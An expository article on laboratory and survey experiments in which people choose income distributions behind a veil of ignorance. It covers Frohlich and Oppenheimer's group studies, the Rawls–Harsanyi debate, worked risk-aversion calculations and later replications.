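# Experiments on choosing payoff distributions behind a veil of ignorance

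## The question and the basic experiment

Behind a veil of ignorance, people choose a distribution of income, or of some other good, without knowing which position in it they will occupy. The idea comes from a thought experiment in moral philosophy and welfare economics, in which not knowing one's position gives even a selfish person a reason to consider everyone in the society. Since the 1980s, researchers have also run it as an experiment with volunteers and money. The volunteers see several ways of dividing payoffs among a handful of positions, choose one, and then learn their own position by random draw.

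The early experiments grew out of a dispute between two scholars who had used the same thought experiment. John Rawls, an American political philosopher, expected people behind the veil to make the worst-off position as good as possible. John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-American economist, expected them to maximise average utility, where utility is the number economists use for how much an outcome is worth to a person. Neither tested his answer by asking people. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) argued in *Choosing Justice*, a book about their experiments with students in North America and Poland, that what people would agree to under stated conditions is a question of fact. They thought a philosopher who answers it alone is influenced by their own temperament and experience.

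### One device, two predictions

The equal-chance version of the device is older than Rawls's. The economist William Vickrey gave it one paragraph in 1945, and Harsanyi arrived at it independently in two pages in 1953, according to the history in Mongin's *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (2001). Vickrey imagined a person who must pick an economy to join and who has "an equal chance of landing in the shoes of each member". If the economy has n members, and the person would enjoy utility u₁ in the first member's place, u₂ in the second's and so on, then the value of joining is

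V = (1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ.

A person's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability. If the person has equal odds of being each member of a society, this equals the society's average utility. Anyone who maximises expected utility under these odds therefore ranks societies as a utilitarian would, out of self-interest alone.

From 1955 on, Harsanyi required more ignorance than Vickrey had, asking the chooser to imagine having the tastes as well as the income of whoever holds a position. Mongin thinks a moral judgement requires this, because someone who judges every position by their own tastes has not really set aside their own point of view. Laboratory participants keep their own tastes, so their situation is closer to Vickrey's.

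Rawls's veil, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), hides much more. The parties do not know their class, talents, strength, intelligence, idea of a good life, or even "their special psychological propensities". They also do not know the probabilities of the outcomes. Instead of maximizing expected utility, they follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Applied to whole societies, the rule leads to the difference principle, which permits an inequality only if it benefits the least advantaged. Rawls did not recommend maximin for everyday choices. He thought it reasonable where people cannot estimate probabilities, care little for gains above a secure minimum, and face alternatives with grave risks.

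Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, answered with a choice between two jobs. One is dull, badly paid and in New York, where the person already lives. The other is excellent but in Chicago, and taking it requires a flight. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, so the maximin rule forbids the trip, however unlikely the crash and however good the job, just as it would forbid ever crossing a street.

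Harsanyi also argued that a chooser cannot do without probabilities. If someone must choose between a bet that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses, the choice reveals which result they treat as at least as likely as the other. He argued that choosing by maximin amounts to treating the worst position as almost certain to be one's own, and he saw no rational justification for that. Rawls had argued that a cautious choice would be easier to justify to one's descendants. Harsanyi replied that every descendant except the worst-off one could complain that an ancestor had given too much away.

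The economist Kenneth Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, distinguished two grounds for maximin in Rawls's book. One is that no well-founded probabilities exist behind the veil, which Arrow regarded as part of an old and unresolved controversy. The other is that whole lives are at stake, which makes great caution reasonable. Arrow thought this second ground separated Rawls from Harsanyi much less than Rawls supposed, because the utilities in Harsanyi's average already include risk aversion, the willingness to give up expected payoff for a safer payoff to oneself. A person who values the step from $10,000 to $20,000 far more than the step from $20,000 to $30,000 will insure against poverty while maximising expected utility. Harsanyi's choosers may have any degree of risk aversion, and Arrow pointed out that as it grows without limit, their expected-utility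 ranking of societies approaches the maximin ranking.

Harsanyi's theory predicts that people will choose the average-maximising rule, which takes the distribution with the highest average payoff in money, only if they are neutral to risk. Frohlich and Oppenheimer nevertheless used this rule to represent Harsanyi's view, and the maximin rule, also in money, to represent Rawls's. They expected neither rule to win, because a model by Roger Howe and John Roemer suggested that moderately risk-averse people would agree on a guaranteed minimum and leave incomes free above it.

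In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called the maximin standard of fair distribution and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things", and gave reasons for the standard that do not depend on the rule. A laboratory result about choice therefore bears on Rawls's prediction of what people would choose, but only indirectly on those other reasons.

### The experiment step by step

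In its basic form the experiment runs from a menu of distributions to a choice, then to a random assignment, then to payment. Frohlich and Oppenheimer seated five students at separate desks and gave each of them a booklet that described four rules for judging distributions:

- The maximin rule: choose the distribution whose lowest payoff is highest. The booklet called this maximising the floor income.
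- The average-maximising rule: choose the distribution with the highest average payoff.
- A floor constraint: guarantee everyone some minimum payoff, then choose the highest average among the distributions that meet it.
- A range constraint: cap the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs, then choose the highest average among the distributions within the cap.

Students who wanted a constraint had to specify its size in dollars. They ranked the rules and had to pass a test on them before continuing. Each student then picked a rule for each of four menus, which determined the distribution, and drew a slip of paper from a bag to find out their income class. They earned $1 for every $10,000 that the class received. The slip also listed what the same class would have received under the other rules. After these individual rounds, the five students discussed the rules together and tried to agree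 on one, for higher stakes. Most groups agreed on a floor constraint.

The students knew more about the odds than Rawls's parties, who know nothing about them, but less than Vickrey's chooser, who knows them exactly. The paid menus showed the average income of each distribution but not the share of the population in each class, and the shares changed from menu to menu. From the average, a student could work out only roughly whether the rich classes were large or small.

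In the laboratory, as in the thought experiment, people commit themselves to a distribution before they know their position in it, so nobody can favour a position they already hold. The laboratory also adds consequences, because participants must live with the distribution they pick, if only for the length of a session, and this gives them a reason to think about it. *Strategic Choices for Redistribution and the Veil of Ignorance* (Gerber, Nicklisch and Voigt, 2013) contrasts the real decisions of its participants with Rawls's use of the veil as a hypothetical device.

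The experiment still leaves out much of Rawls's thought experiment. Rawls's parties choose principles for the basic institutions of a society, covering liberties and opportunities as well as income, and they choose for a lifetime and for their descendants. The students chose rules for dividing money, and in the individual rounds the sums were mostly a few dollars or less. They knew their sex, family background, politics and appetite for risk. The veil hid only which slip of paper they would draw. Frohlich and Oppenheimer admitted that the stakes fell far short of life chances, but defended the experiment as an approximation, much as one tests a theory of motion without a perfect vacuum. Scholars dispute whether it is close enough to count as a test of Rawls.

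### A worked menu

The booklet's sample menu shows how much choices under the four rules can differ. It had four distributions of yearly household income, given here in thousands of dollars.

| Income class | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 32 | 28 | 31 | 21 |
| Medium high | 27 | 22 | 24 | 20 |
| Medium | 24 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Medium low | 13 | 17 | 16 | 16 |
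| Low | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Average, equal classes | 21.6 | 20.0 | 21.2 | 18.2 |
| Range | 20 | 15 | 17 | 6 |

The averages treat the five classes as equally likely, which is a simplification. In the booklet's illustration, 5 per cent of the population was in the high class, 10 per cent in medium high, 50 per cent in medium, 25 per cent in medium low and 10 per cent in low. Weighting the classes by these shares lowers all four averages, to 20.75, 19.15, 19.85 and 18.05, but leaves their order unchanged.

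The average-maximising rule leads to distribution 1, and the maximin rule to distribution 4. A floor constraint of $14,000 rules out distributions 1 and 2, leaving distribution 3 with the highest average. A range constraint of $17,000 rules out only distribution 1, which also leaves distribution 3 with the highest average. One advantage of having people choose a rule and state the size of any constraint is that it shows whether they cared about the floor or the range, which a choice of distribution 3 alone would not.

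A floor constraint can reproduce either of the pure rules, depending on where people set the floor. A floor of $12,000 excludes nothing, so the outcome is distribution 1, while a floor of $15,000 leads to distribution 4.

Suppose the chooser cares only about their own income from the draw. How cautious must they be to prefer distribution 4? A standard measure of caution is the coefficient r in the constant relative risk aversion utility function, which gives an income of x the utility x^(1−r)/(1−r), or the logarithm of x when r equals 1. The coefficient is zero for someone who looks only at the average, and it rises with caution. Shrinking every income in the same proportion, for instance from $14,000 to $1.40, doesn't change how the function ranks the distributions.

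Distributions 3 and 4 both contain an income of 21 and an income of 16, and these cancel. The comparison comes down to 31, 24 and 14 in distribution 3 against 20, 19 and 15 in distribution 4. For a coefficient above 1, distribution 4 is better when

20^(1−r) + 19^(1−r) + 15^(1−r) < 31^(1−r) + 24^(1−r) + 14^(1−r).

At r = 6 the left side is still about 0.7 per cent larger. The two sides are equal at about r = 6.06, and at higher values the person prefers the maximin distribution. The next table gives the certainty equivalent of each distribution, which is the sure income (in thousands) that the person would accept in exchange for the draw.

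| Coefficient r | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6 | 20.0 | 21.2 | 18.2 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 19.4 | 20.4 | 18.0 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 18.1 | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| 6 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 17.31 | 17.29 |
| 10 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 16.2 | 16.8 |

A person with a coefficient of 6 is very cautious and would take about $11,400 for certain over a coin flip between $10,000 and $20,000. The threshold is this high because distribution 4 raises the lowest income by only $1,000 and lowers the average by $3,000. With the booklet's own class sizes, the threshold rises to about 8, because the chance of being in the lowest class is then one in ten. The calculation also assumes the person has only the income on the menu to live on. A student who thinks of a $1.40 payoff as a small addition to other money would need an even larger coefficient to choose distribution 4.

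At the other end, a self-interested person prefers distribution 3 to distribution 1 once the coefficient passes about 0.6. That is mild risk aversion, since such a person would accept roughly $14,500 in place of the same coin flip. Distribution 3 is therefore the best choice for every coefficient between about 0.6 and 6. A participant who sets a floor of $14,000 on this menu may be doing what Harsanyi's theory implies for a slightly cautious person, even though the rule labeled as Harsanyi's in the experiment leads to distribution 1. In a review chapter of *The Distributional Impact of Risk Heterogeneity, Risk Responsibility and Control* (2014), Tausch, Jan Potters and Arno Riedl likewise note that risk aversion could explain why people choose a safety net.

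Besides caution for themselves, participants may be motivated by inequality aversion, the willingness to give up payoff for a more equal outcome beyond any wish to protect oneself. Choosing distribution 2 can reveal this motive. Adding up the incomes from the bottom, in thousands of dollars, gives running totals of 14, 30, 51, 75 and 106 for distribution 3, and 13, 30, 50, 72 and 100 for distribution 2. If the classes are equal in size, no self-interested person who dislikes risk would choose distribution 2, since its running total is never higher and is usually lower. But a range constraint of $15,000 selects distribution 2. A participant who understands the menu and still insists on that constraint accepts a lower average and a lower floor than in distribution 3 in exchange for a smaller gap, which caution cannot explain.

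A choice of distribution 4 is much harder to interpret. One participant who chooses it may have a coefficient of 7 and not care about anyone else's income. Another may have a coefficient of 1, which makes the draw from distribution 3 worth about $2,300 more to them, but be willing to give that up to live in a group where the gap between top and bottom is $6,000 instead of $17,000. A third, with a coefficient of 3, needs to value the smaller gap at only about $1,100 to make the same choice. All three would count as followers of the maximin rule. Telling them apart requires a lottery control, a second choice with the same odds and amounts in which nobody else gets paid.

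## Groups that must agree on a rule

Frohlich and Oppenheimer wanted to know whether people who did not know their future position could agree on a rule, and if so, which one. They did not use a lottery control. The main part of the session was a discussion among the five students, followed by a vote that had to be unanimous. The individual rounds mainly prepared the students for this discussion and vote. Cheryl Eavey worked on the design with Frohlich and Oppenheimer and co-wrote their first papers on the results.

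### The group stage

Before the discussion, each student privately ranked the four rules three times: on first reading about them, after the test, and after the paid choices. Students ranked the rules again after the group decided. Each time, they also marked how sure they felt on a scale from 1 to 5.

The experimenters then announced that they had prepared a large set of new distributions, each with five payoffs, and that the stakes would be much higher than before. They did not show the students these distributions or say how many there were. If the group agreed on a rule, the experimenters would use the rule to pick a distribution from the set, and each student would draw an income class in it. If the group failed to agree, the experimenters would pick a distribution at random, and the students would draw their classes in the same way.

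Any student could propose a rule that was not among the four, as long as it did not name a person who would benefit and could single out a distribution from any possible set. The second condition excluded strict equality, because the set might not contain an equal distribution, but a group could still ask for the smallest possible range. A group that wanted a floor constraint could set the floor as a dollar amount or as an amount below the highest floor in the set. If the floor it chose was higher than any in the set, the group got the distribution with the highest floor.

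Students had to talk for at least five minutes and averaged about 25. All five had to agree to end the discussion, first aloud and then by secret ballot. They then voted on the rules two at a time, again in secret. A rule won only if all five students supported it against every other rule on the agenda. When no rule won, any member could ask for more discussion and a new vote.

The unanimity requirement comes from Rawls, whose parties must all accept the same principles. In the laboratory it gave each student a fairly weak veto. A student who blocked a floor constraint in the hope of a higher average would get a random distribution, which could easily have both a low floor and a low average, so giving way would often be the better choice. The procedure therefore favoured rules that nobody disliked very much.

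### What the groups chose

Frohlich and Oppenheimer report 98 experiments with students from Manitoba, Maryland, Florida State and Warsaw universities. The experimenters imposed a rule on ten groups and asked the other 88 to choose one, allowing five of these to decide by majority. Of the 83 groups that had to be unanimous, 76 agreed on a rule. The seven that failed were all in Warsaw, where the experimenters had mistakenly called for a vote after five minutes and paid the students after the first deadlock. The North American groups could keep talking, and all of them agreed.

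Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, 63 (78 per cent) chose a floor constraint, 10 the average-maximising rule, 7 a range constraint and 1 the maximin rule. The total includes 18 Maryland groups whose members then earned their incomes by working. None of those groups chose the average-maximising or maximin rule. Without them, the share choosing a floor constraint is similar, at 48 of 63 groups (76 per cent). Most groups also chose a floor constraint in the versions that left out the word "justice", widened the spread of payoffs or framed the payoffs as losses.

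The floors that the groups set differed a good deal more than their choice of rule.

| Site | Groups with a dollar floor | Mean floor | Median floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida State | 10 | $11,272 | $10,500 |
| Manitoba | 13 | $10,269 | $10,500 |
| Maryland | 29 | $10,983 | $11,850 |
| Warsaw | 9 | $19,733 | $21,600 |

The three North American means are a little above $10,000 a year, the figure the researchers used as a poverty line, but individual groups set floors ranging from $2,000 to $24,000. Two more Maryland groups set the floor by a formula based on average income.

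### The students' reasons

Most members of nearly all the groups worried about people falling below some minimum. Some talked about hunger and housing. Others thought that very poor people stay poor because they cannot afford food or education, or that poverty leads to crime, which costs everyone money. Self-protection was another motive, and one student liked the floor constraint because "you're not going to walk away empty".

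The main argument against a high floor was that it would weaken the incentive to work. Members of one group thought that with a floor of $18,000, people would not bother to get a degree. Some students also argued that people have a right to what they earn. One student said that welfare is not justice, and when another replied that a civilised society should be able to support 10 per cent of its people, the first suggested 2 per cent instead.

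Few students wanted a range constraint, since it would limit how much anyone could earn. Most groups settled on a floor with no ceiling because it addressed the worry about poverty and left people free to get rich. One group chose the average-maximising rule after a member insisted on judging the society from outside, "as if I'm some kind of god". Another member said, "I just hope to hell I don't find myself on the bottom".

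Work and incentives came up surprisingly often, given that nobody worked for the payoffs in most of these experiments. A slip of paper determined each person's payoff, so a high floor could not make anyone lazy and nobody had earned anything. Students who raised these points were thinking about a real society, which the booklet encouraged by describing the payoffs as yearly family incomes. Frohlich and Oppenheimer found that a few groups talked mainly about the money at stake, most talked about society, and many moved between the two. The result therefore reflects both opinions about the welfare state and choice under risk, in proportions that are hard to determine.

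### Did the students' backgrounds decide the outcome?

The veil hid only the result of the draw, so a student who expected a good career might have voted with that career in mind. One student did tell the group that they planned on making "a hell of a lot of money". Frohlich and Oppenheimer thought such influences would undermine their results, because if different types of students chose different rules, the choices would reflect the students' own circumstances and could not count as impartial.

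They therefore looked for differences between the students and checked whether these predicted the groups' choices. The clearest contrast was between Poland and North America. The Polish students were about two years older on average, much less likely to say that they had come for the money (2.0 against 3.6 on a five-point scale), and more supportive of redistribution (an average of 15.3 against 13.3 on an index from 4 to 20). Yet most groups in both places chose a floor constraint. In Warsaw, nine groups chose it, two chose a range constraint and one chose the average-maximising rule. Under the same experimental conditions, 14 North American groups chose a floor constraint and none chose either of the other two.

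A logit model, which estimates how likely each choice is given a set of predictors, gave the same result. Students' social and economic background did not predict which rule their group chose, but their private rankings just before the discussion did. This suggests that the procedure had not simply pushed groups towards a rule regardless of what the members wanted.

The first of these findings is weaker than it looks. The model covered 79 groups, only 17 of which chose something other than a floor constraint, so it could have detected only a large effect. The participants were also all university students, who may have shared expectations, such as not ending up poor, that comparing them with one another would not reveal.

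Groups whose members were more in favour of redistribution did set higher floors, and the index of these views alone accounted for 44 per cent of the variation among groups. Each extra point on the index went with a floor about $1,900 higher. At that rate, the two-point difference between Polish and North American students would explain less than half of the nearly $9,000 gap between their average floors. Adding the site to the model raised the share of variation explained to 57 per cent. Demographic and economic characteristics again added nothing.

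Frohlich and Oppenheimer interpret this as two separate processes, in which impartial reasoning leads groups to the rule and bargaining among people with different values then settles the amount. This reasonably describes the discussions. But the amount determines what the poorest member gets, so the students' existing opinions influenced the part of the decision with the most direct effect on the payoffs.

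The researchers also tested whether risk aversion explained the choices. They asked students how much they would pay for a lottery ticket with a one-in-four chance of winning $50, and for how much they would sell a ticket with a one-in-three chance. The answers were only weakly related to the floors, and the researchers concluded that the wish for a safety net did not come from risk aversion. But two hypothetical questions measure risk aversion only crudely, so the weak relationship is poor evidence that it played no part.

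### The Polish study and later replications

Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa ran the Warsaw experiments and also published them separately in *Principles of Distributive Justice* (1991), where they compared their groups with the American ones. Most groups in both countries reached a consensus, usually on the highest average with a floor. The students' individual rankings and choices also favored the floor constraint most and the maximin rule least. Lissowski and colleagues concluded that distributive justice should not be reduced to the welfare of the poorest.

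The agreement is more impressive given the political differences between the three places. Poland was under communist rule, Manitoba had a socialist provincial government, and Ronald Reagan was president of the United States. The Polish groups expressed their stronger support for redistribution by setting a higher floor. If they had simply repeated the prevailing politics of their country, one would expect them to have preferred a range constraint or the maximin rule.

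Other researchers ran versions of the experiment elsewhere, keeping the requirement of unanimity. Bond and Park (1991) ran one in Korea and the United States, Jackson and Hill (1995) in Australia, and de la Cruz-Doña and Martina (2000) in the Philippines. Teng, Wang and Yang, in *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, include all three in a survey of veil experiments and conclude that, taken together, these experiments did not support the difference principle. This is broader evidence against Rawls's prediction than the original study could give, but it is less informative about the floor constraint, for which Teng and colleagues make no comparable claim.

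A unanimity requirement can have quite different effects depending on whether people know their positions. Herne and Suojanen (2004) made failure to agree very costly. When participants already knew their positions, 60 per cent followed the maximin rule, but few did behind the veil. One possible explanation is that a person who knows they will be at the bottom has a strong reason to hold out, and the others stand to lose a lot from a deadlock. Behind the veil, nobody knows that they will be at the bottom, so nobody has that reason to hold out.

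### Does the menu favour a compromise?

The most obvious criticism of the experiment is that its menu put a compromise next to two extremes. People who are unsure often take the middle option, and the booklet described the floor constraint as a way of combining a high average with a guaranteed minimum. The four paid menus may have strengthened this tendency by showing students what they would give up under each rule. The next table gives the outcome on each menu in the basic version for the two pure rules and for a floor of $10,000, the floor groups set most often. The first figure is the lowest income and the second is the average, in thousands of dollars.

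| Paid menu | Maximin rule | Floor of $10,000 | Average-maximising rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13.0 / 19.0 | 10.0 / 23.5 | 6.0 / 26.0 |
| B | 13.0 / 14.8 | 11.0 / 20.9 | 8.0 / 23.6 |
| C | 13.0 / 19.5 | 11.0 / 20.7 | 8.0 / 22.4 |
| D | 14.0 / 22.7 | 12.0 / 24.5 | 12.0 / 24.5 |

Menu B makes the maximin rule look particularly bad. Compared with another distribution on the menu, which had a lowest income of $12,500 and an average of $19,200, the maximin distribution gave the poorest class $500 more but lowered average income by $4,400. Frohlich and Oppenheimer acknowledge that, because they assumed redistribution weakens incentives, their menus always paired the average-maximising rule with the lowest floor and the maximin rule with a low average. Students who learned what the rules meant from these menus therefore had some reason to avoid both rules.

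A preference for compromise cannot fully explain why groups chose the floor constraint. The range constraint was also a compromise between a high average and concern for those at the bottom, but groups chose it only 7 times, against 63 for the floor constraint. Groups could also add any rule they liked, and a few invented their own mixtures. The researchers say that before the experiments they had informally expected groups to combine a floor with a ceiling, which makes it less likely that they designed the booklet to produce a floor alone.

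Results look different when the menu has no compromise, although the comparison is imperfect. Jacob, Igersheim and Jaoul-Grammare (2025), in *Unconditional basic income and social preferences*, asked 240 students in Strasbourg to choose individually among distributions for three people. In their example, the maximin option pays 12, 13 and 25, and the option with the highest total pays 7, 13 and 38. The other two options have smaller gaps or payoffs closer to the average, but neither has a lowest payoff between 7 and 12. Of the students they could classify, 48 per cent favoured maximin, 38 per cent the highest total, and 14 per cent equality.

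This suggests that many people will choose maximin when nothing else gives the poorest person a decent minimum. But the Strasbourg students had little reason to be cautious for themselves. Only the choice of the person who turned out to be Player 2 counted, and in the example Player 2 gets 13 under every option. A student who thought this through would see that their choice could affect only the other two players. Their choices are therefore better evidence of concern for others than of how people protect themselves behind a veil.

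Asking people to choose among rules may also be misleading, because many may like the sound of a guaranteed minimum. Lissowski (2000) argued in *Zasady sprawiedliwości dystrybutywnej* that people's rankings of actual distributions are more reliable evidence than the principles they say they prefer. The paid choices only partly meet this objection, since students making them saw the distributions but still had to choose by naming a rule.

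### When is a floor constraint the same as maximin?

Counting groups under "floor constraint" might hide support for Rawls, because a high enough floor gives the same result as the maximin rule. One student warned that setting the floor too high was "kind of like maximizing the floor". A group that asked for an unattainable floor also got the maximin result, because the experiment's procedure gave it the distribution with the highest floor.

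On three of the four paid menus, a floor of $13,000 leaves only the maximin distribution, so a group that set its floor there or higher would have chosen as Rawls predicted. Of the 39 North American groups that set a floor in dollars and did not go on to work for their pay, seven set it at $13,000 or more. One set it at $2,000, which excludes nothing on any of the menus and so amounts to the average-maximising rule. The other 31 set floors in between.

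This calculation is only a rough guide, because the groups' final payoffs came from distributions they had not seen. But it suggests that most North American groups did not want the maximin rule and were willing to let the lowest income fall below its highest possible level in order to raise the average. The Polish floors are harder to interpret. They were nearly twice as high as the North American ones, so many of them may have been close to maximin in practice. Although the two samples made similar choices of rule, they may have differed in how much protection they wanted for the poorest.

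It remains unclear why people want a floor. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who argued in 1973 that Rawls's reasons for maximin are really reasons for insuring against disaster. People insure their houses against fire, but they do not give up every other advantage to make their worst outcome as good as it can be. On this reading, people choose a floor to protect themselves. But someone with no fear for themselves could equally choose it because they cannot accept that others go hungry. The transcripts contain both arguments, sometimes from the same student, and a group's decision cannot show which motive led to it.

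### Did discussion change minds or wear them down?

The table gives the percentage of students who privately ranked each rule first, showing how opinions changed during the session. About 410 students took part in each ranking.

| Rule ranked first | At the start | Just before the discussion | After the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor constraint | 57 | 57 | 70 |
| Average-maximising rule | 20 | 26 | 19 |
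| Range constraint | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| Maximin rule | 10 | 7 | 4 |

The floor constraint was already the most popular rule before students had earned any money or spoken to each other. This is the best evidence against the claim that discussion created the result. The maximin rule was unpopular when students were thinking alone.

Discussion nevertheless changed some students' views. Only 14 of the 236 students who had ranked the floor constraint first moved away from it during the group stage, while 40 of the 105 who had favoured the average-maximising rule gave it up. Students also became more confident in their rankings. Frohlich and Oppenheimer took these changes as evidence that the discussion had brought out impartial reasoning. They thought that an experiment that left opinions unchanged would be no better than a survey.

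Pressure to conform could produce the same changes. If about 57 per cent of students favour the floor constraint beforehand and groups of five are formed at random, about 64 per cent of the groups will contain at least three supporters. If minorities usually gave way to majorities, this alone would account for most of the groups that chose a floor constraint. Minorities often did give way, since every member's own first choice matched the group's rule in only 20 of the 76 unanimous groups. The researchers describe many of the decisions as political compromises and point out that Rawls did not require everyone to personally prefer the principle on which they agree.

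The secret ballots gave dissenters some protection, but a lone holdout would still have prolonged the session for everyone. In Warsaw, seven groups had not agreed when the experimenters stopped the discussion after five minutes, compared with only about a dozen Polish groups that had. This also suggests that unanimity depended on having enough time to persuade the minority or tire them out, but the results do not show which happened.

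The ten groups that had no choice offer a partial check. The experimenters told these 50 students that a floor constraint of $9,900 would apply. The number who ranked the floor constraint first was 25 both before and after the announcement, so students did not shift just to please the experimenters. But these groups neither discussed the rules nor voted on them, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer accept that their design cannot separate the effects of discussion from those of voting. Telling impartial reasoning from conformity would also require people who choose privately behind the same veil, and groups that hold the same discussion without a veil.

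### What authority does agreement have?

Frohlich and Oppenheimer's boldest claim is that their experiments bear on which principles of justice are valid. They assume that a principle is valid if everyone would accept it under ideal conditions of impartiality, and they say their experiments approximate those conditions. A principle that groups unanimously adopt in the laboratory therefore has a claim to be valid, and one that wins no substantial support there is presumably not valid. By this standard, the floor constraint has a claim to validity and the maximin rule does not.

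They acknowledge many of the gaps in this argument. Their participants were students, their groups had only five members, and a typical session lasted one to two hours. Their defence of the experiment as an approximation depends on their view that a theory about impartial choice is interesting only if people's choices get closer to its predictions as the conditions get closer to the ideal.

A fair test would vary how much participants know about themselves and check whether their choices move towards maximin, towards the highest average or towards neither. The researchers varied the payoffs, the wording, the country and the source of income, but they did not systematically vary self-knowledge. The results therefore show what students choose under one rather distant approximation of Rawls's veil, but not how a thicker veil would change those choices.

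Rawls had rejected mixed rules of this kind partly because he did not see how people behind a veil could agree on where to set the minimum. Frohlich and Oppenheimer reply that every group which chose the floor constraint did agree on an amount, and that a fair floor must depend on what a society can afford, so a medieval village would rightly choose a lower one than a modern city. This explains differences between rich and poor societies, but not why groups of North American students, all thinking about the same kind of society, set floors ranging from $2,000 to $23,400. Unanimous agreement therefore supports, at most, having some guaranteed minimum and no ceiling, because groups that agree on a floor constraint can still disagree widely about how much a poor household should get.

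## Individual choices between imagined societies

Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students had to agree unanimously on a rule in groups of five. From the 1990s, economists also used questionnaires that people answer individually. Each participant reads about the incomes in two societies and picks the society that would be better for an imagined grandchild, whose place in the income range is random. In some versions, participants choose a society for themselves instead. Usually the answers do not affect what anyone is paid.

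Choosing for a grandchild makes the veil easier to imagine, because adults know roughly what they earn but not what a grandchild will earn. The questionnaire also states the incomes in each society, which ordinary surveys about redistribution do not. In *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) use Kuhn's study of Germany to show why this matters. Eastern Germans wanted more redistribution than Western Germans at every age. The two groups agreed on how unequal pay should be, but Eastern Germans believed that actual pay was more unequal.

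### From a pair of societies to a coefficient

Suppose yearly incomes in society A are spread evenly from $10,000 to $50,000, so the grandchild is equally likely to end up anywhere in that range. In society B they are spread evenly from $20,000 to $25,000. Moving from A to B doubles the lowest income but cuts the average from $30,000 to $22,500.

If the chooser cares only about the grandchild's income and has the constant relative risk aversion utility function, the expected utility of an income that is equally likely to fall anywhere between a and b is

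[b^(2−r) − a^(2−r)] / [(1−r)(2−r)(b−a)],

with a separate formula when r is 1 or 2. At r = 3 this simplifies to −1/(2ab), so only the product of the lowest and highest incomes matters. The product is the same in both societies, since 10 × 50 and 20 × 25 both equal 500. A person with a coefficient of 3 is therefore indifferent between them. Someone who picks B has a higher coefficient, and someone who picks A has a lower one.

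One answer gives only an upper or a lower limit. To narrow it down, the researcher keeps A and changes the alternative.

| Incomes in the alternative to A | Average income | Coefficient above which people prefer it to A |
|---|---|---|
| $14,000 to $44,000 | $29,000 | 0.9 |
| $15,000 to $40,000 | $27,500 | 1.6 |
| $20,000 to $30,000 | $25,000 | 2.1 |
| $20,000 to $25,000 | $22,500 | 3.0 |
| $18,000 to $22,000 | $20,000 | 4.2 |

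A person who accepts the third alternative but not the fourth has a coefficient between about 2.1 and 3.

It is hard to judge whether such a coefficient is high. Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2025), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, point out that a coefficient of 3 justifies taking $8 from one person to give $1 to someone half as rich. A coefficient of 2 justifies taking $4, which still sounds extreme because three quarters of the money disappears. Yet a coefficient of at least 2 also follows from a rule that many people would find reasonable, that a transfer is worthwhile if the richer person loses the same percentage of income as the poorer person gains. Fleurbaey and Zambrano conclude that how researchers present a coefficient may influence which one people endorse.

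One suggested thought experiment involves two people with equal incomes, one of whom could become limitlessly rich at the other's expense. With a coefficient of 1 or less, the other person could justifiably lose everything. With a coefficient of 2, they could lose at most half their income, and with 3, about 30 per cent. A chooser behind the veil with a coefficient of 3 would refuse to give up a guaranteed $30,000 for a coin flip between unlimited wealth and any income below about $21,000.

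### What the studies found

Johannesson and Gerdtham (1995) ran an early trial, *A pilot test of using the veil of ignorance approach*, that varied both the average income of the societies and its distribution. Respondents were willing to give up 1 Swedish krona in the richer group to gain 0.35 in the poorer one. If the groups are the same size, someone who wanted the highest average would demand at least a full krona in return, while a maximin chooser would accept any gain. The respondents were in between, counting a krona for the poorer group about 2.9 times as heavily as one for the richer group.

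This weight did not depend on how far apart the two groups' incomes were, which is a problem for any method that gives each person a single coefficient. With a coefficient of 1.5, for example, a krona for the poorer group should count 2.8 times as much when the richer group has twice the income, and 5.2 times as much when it has three times the income. The respondents may simply have favoured whichever group was poorer.

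Later studies estimated the coefficient directly. Carlsson, Gupta and Johansson-Stenman (2003), in *Choosing from behind a veil of ignorance in India*, found a median of about 3 among Indian students, whatever their caste. A strong difference between castes would have suggested that students were answering from their own position, which a real veil would hide. Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005), in *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?*, put the median between 2 and 3. Fleurbaey and Zambrano cite similar averages from more recent surveys of attitudes to inequality, 2.9 among students and 3.27 in a representative sample from Ontario.

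These figures fit the group experiments better than either pure rule does. On the sample menu in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's booklet, with classes of equal size, a coefficient of 2 or 3 leads to the same distribution as a floor of $14,000. The typical respondent is much more cautious than the average-maximising rule requires, but less cautious than maximin requires.

The coefficient may still overstate people's caution, because it is calculated as if they cared only about the grandchild's income. Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala (2002), in *Measuring Future Grandparents' Preferences for Equality and Relative Standing*, found that people also cared strongly about relative income, meaning income compared with what others earn. Someone who cares about relative income loses less by choosing the poorer society, since everyone else there is poorer too. If people valued an income only after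 dividing it by the square root of the society's average, they would be indifferent between societies A and B at a coefficient of about 1.6, but a researcher who ignored relative income would report 3.

### Who counts as a maximin chooser?

Teng and colleagues include the studies from 1995, 2002 and 2003 among the veil experiments that gave the difference principle little support. The method cannot show exactly how many respondents followed the maximin rule, but it can set an upper limit. In the table above, a maximin chooser takes the alternative every time, but so does anyone with a coefficient above 4.2. A researcher could extend the series, but even an alternative in which everyone earned between $11,000 and $12,000 would attract people with a coefficient of about 40, who are still not following maximin.

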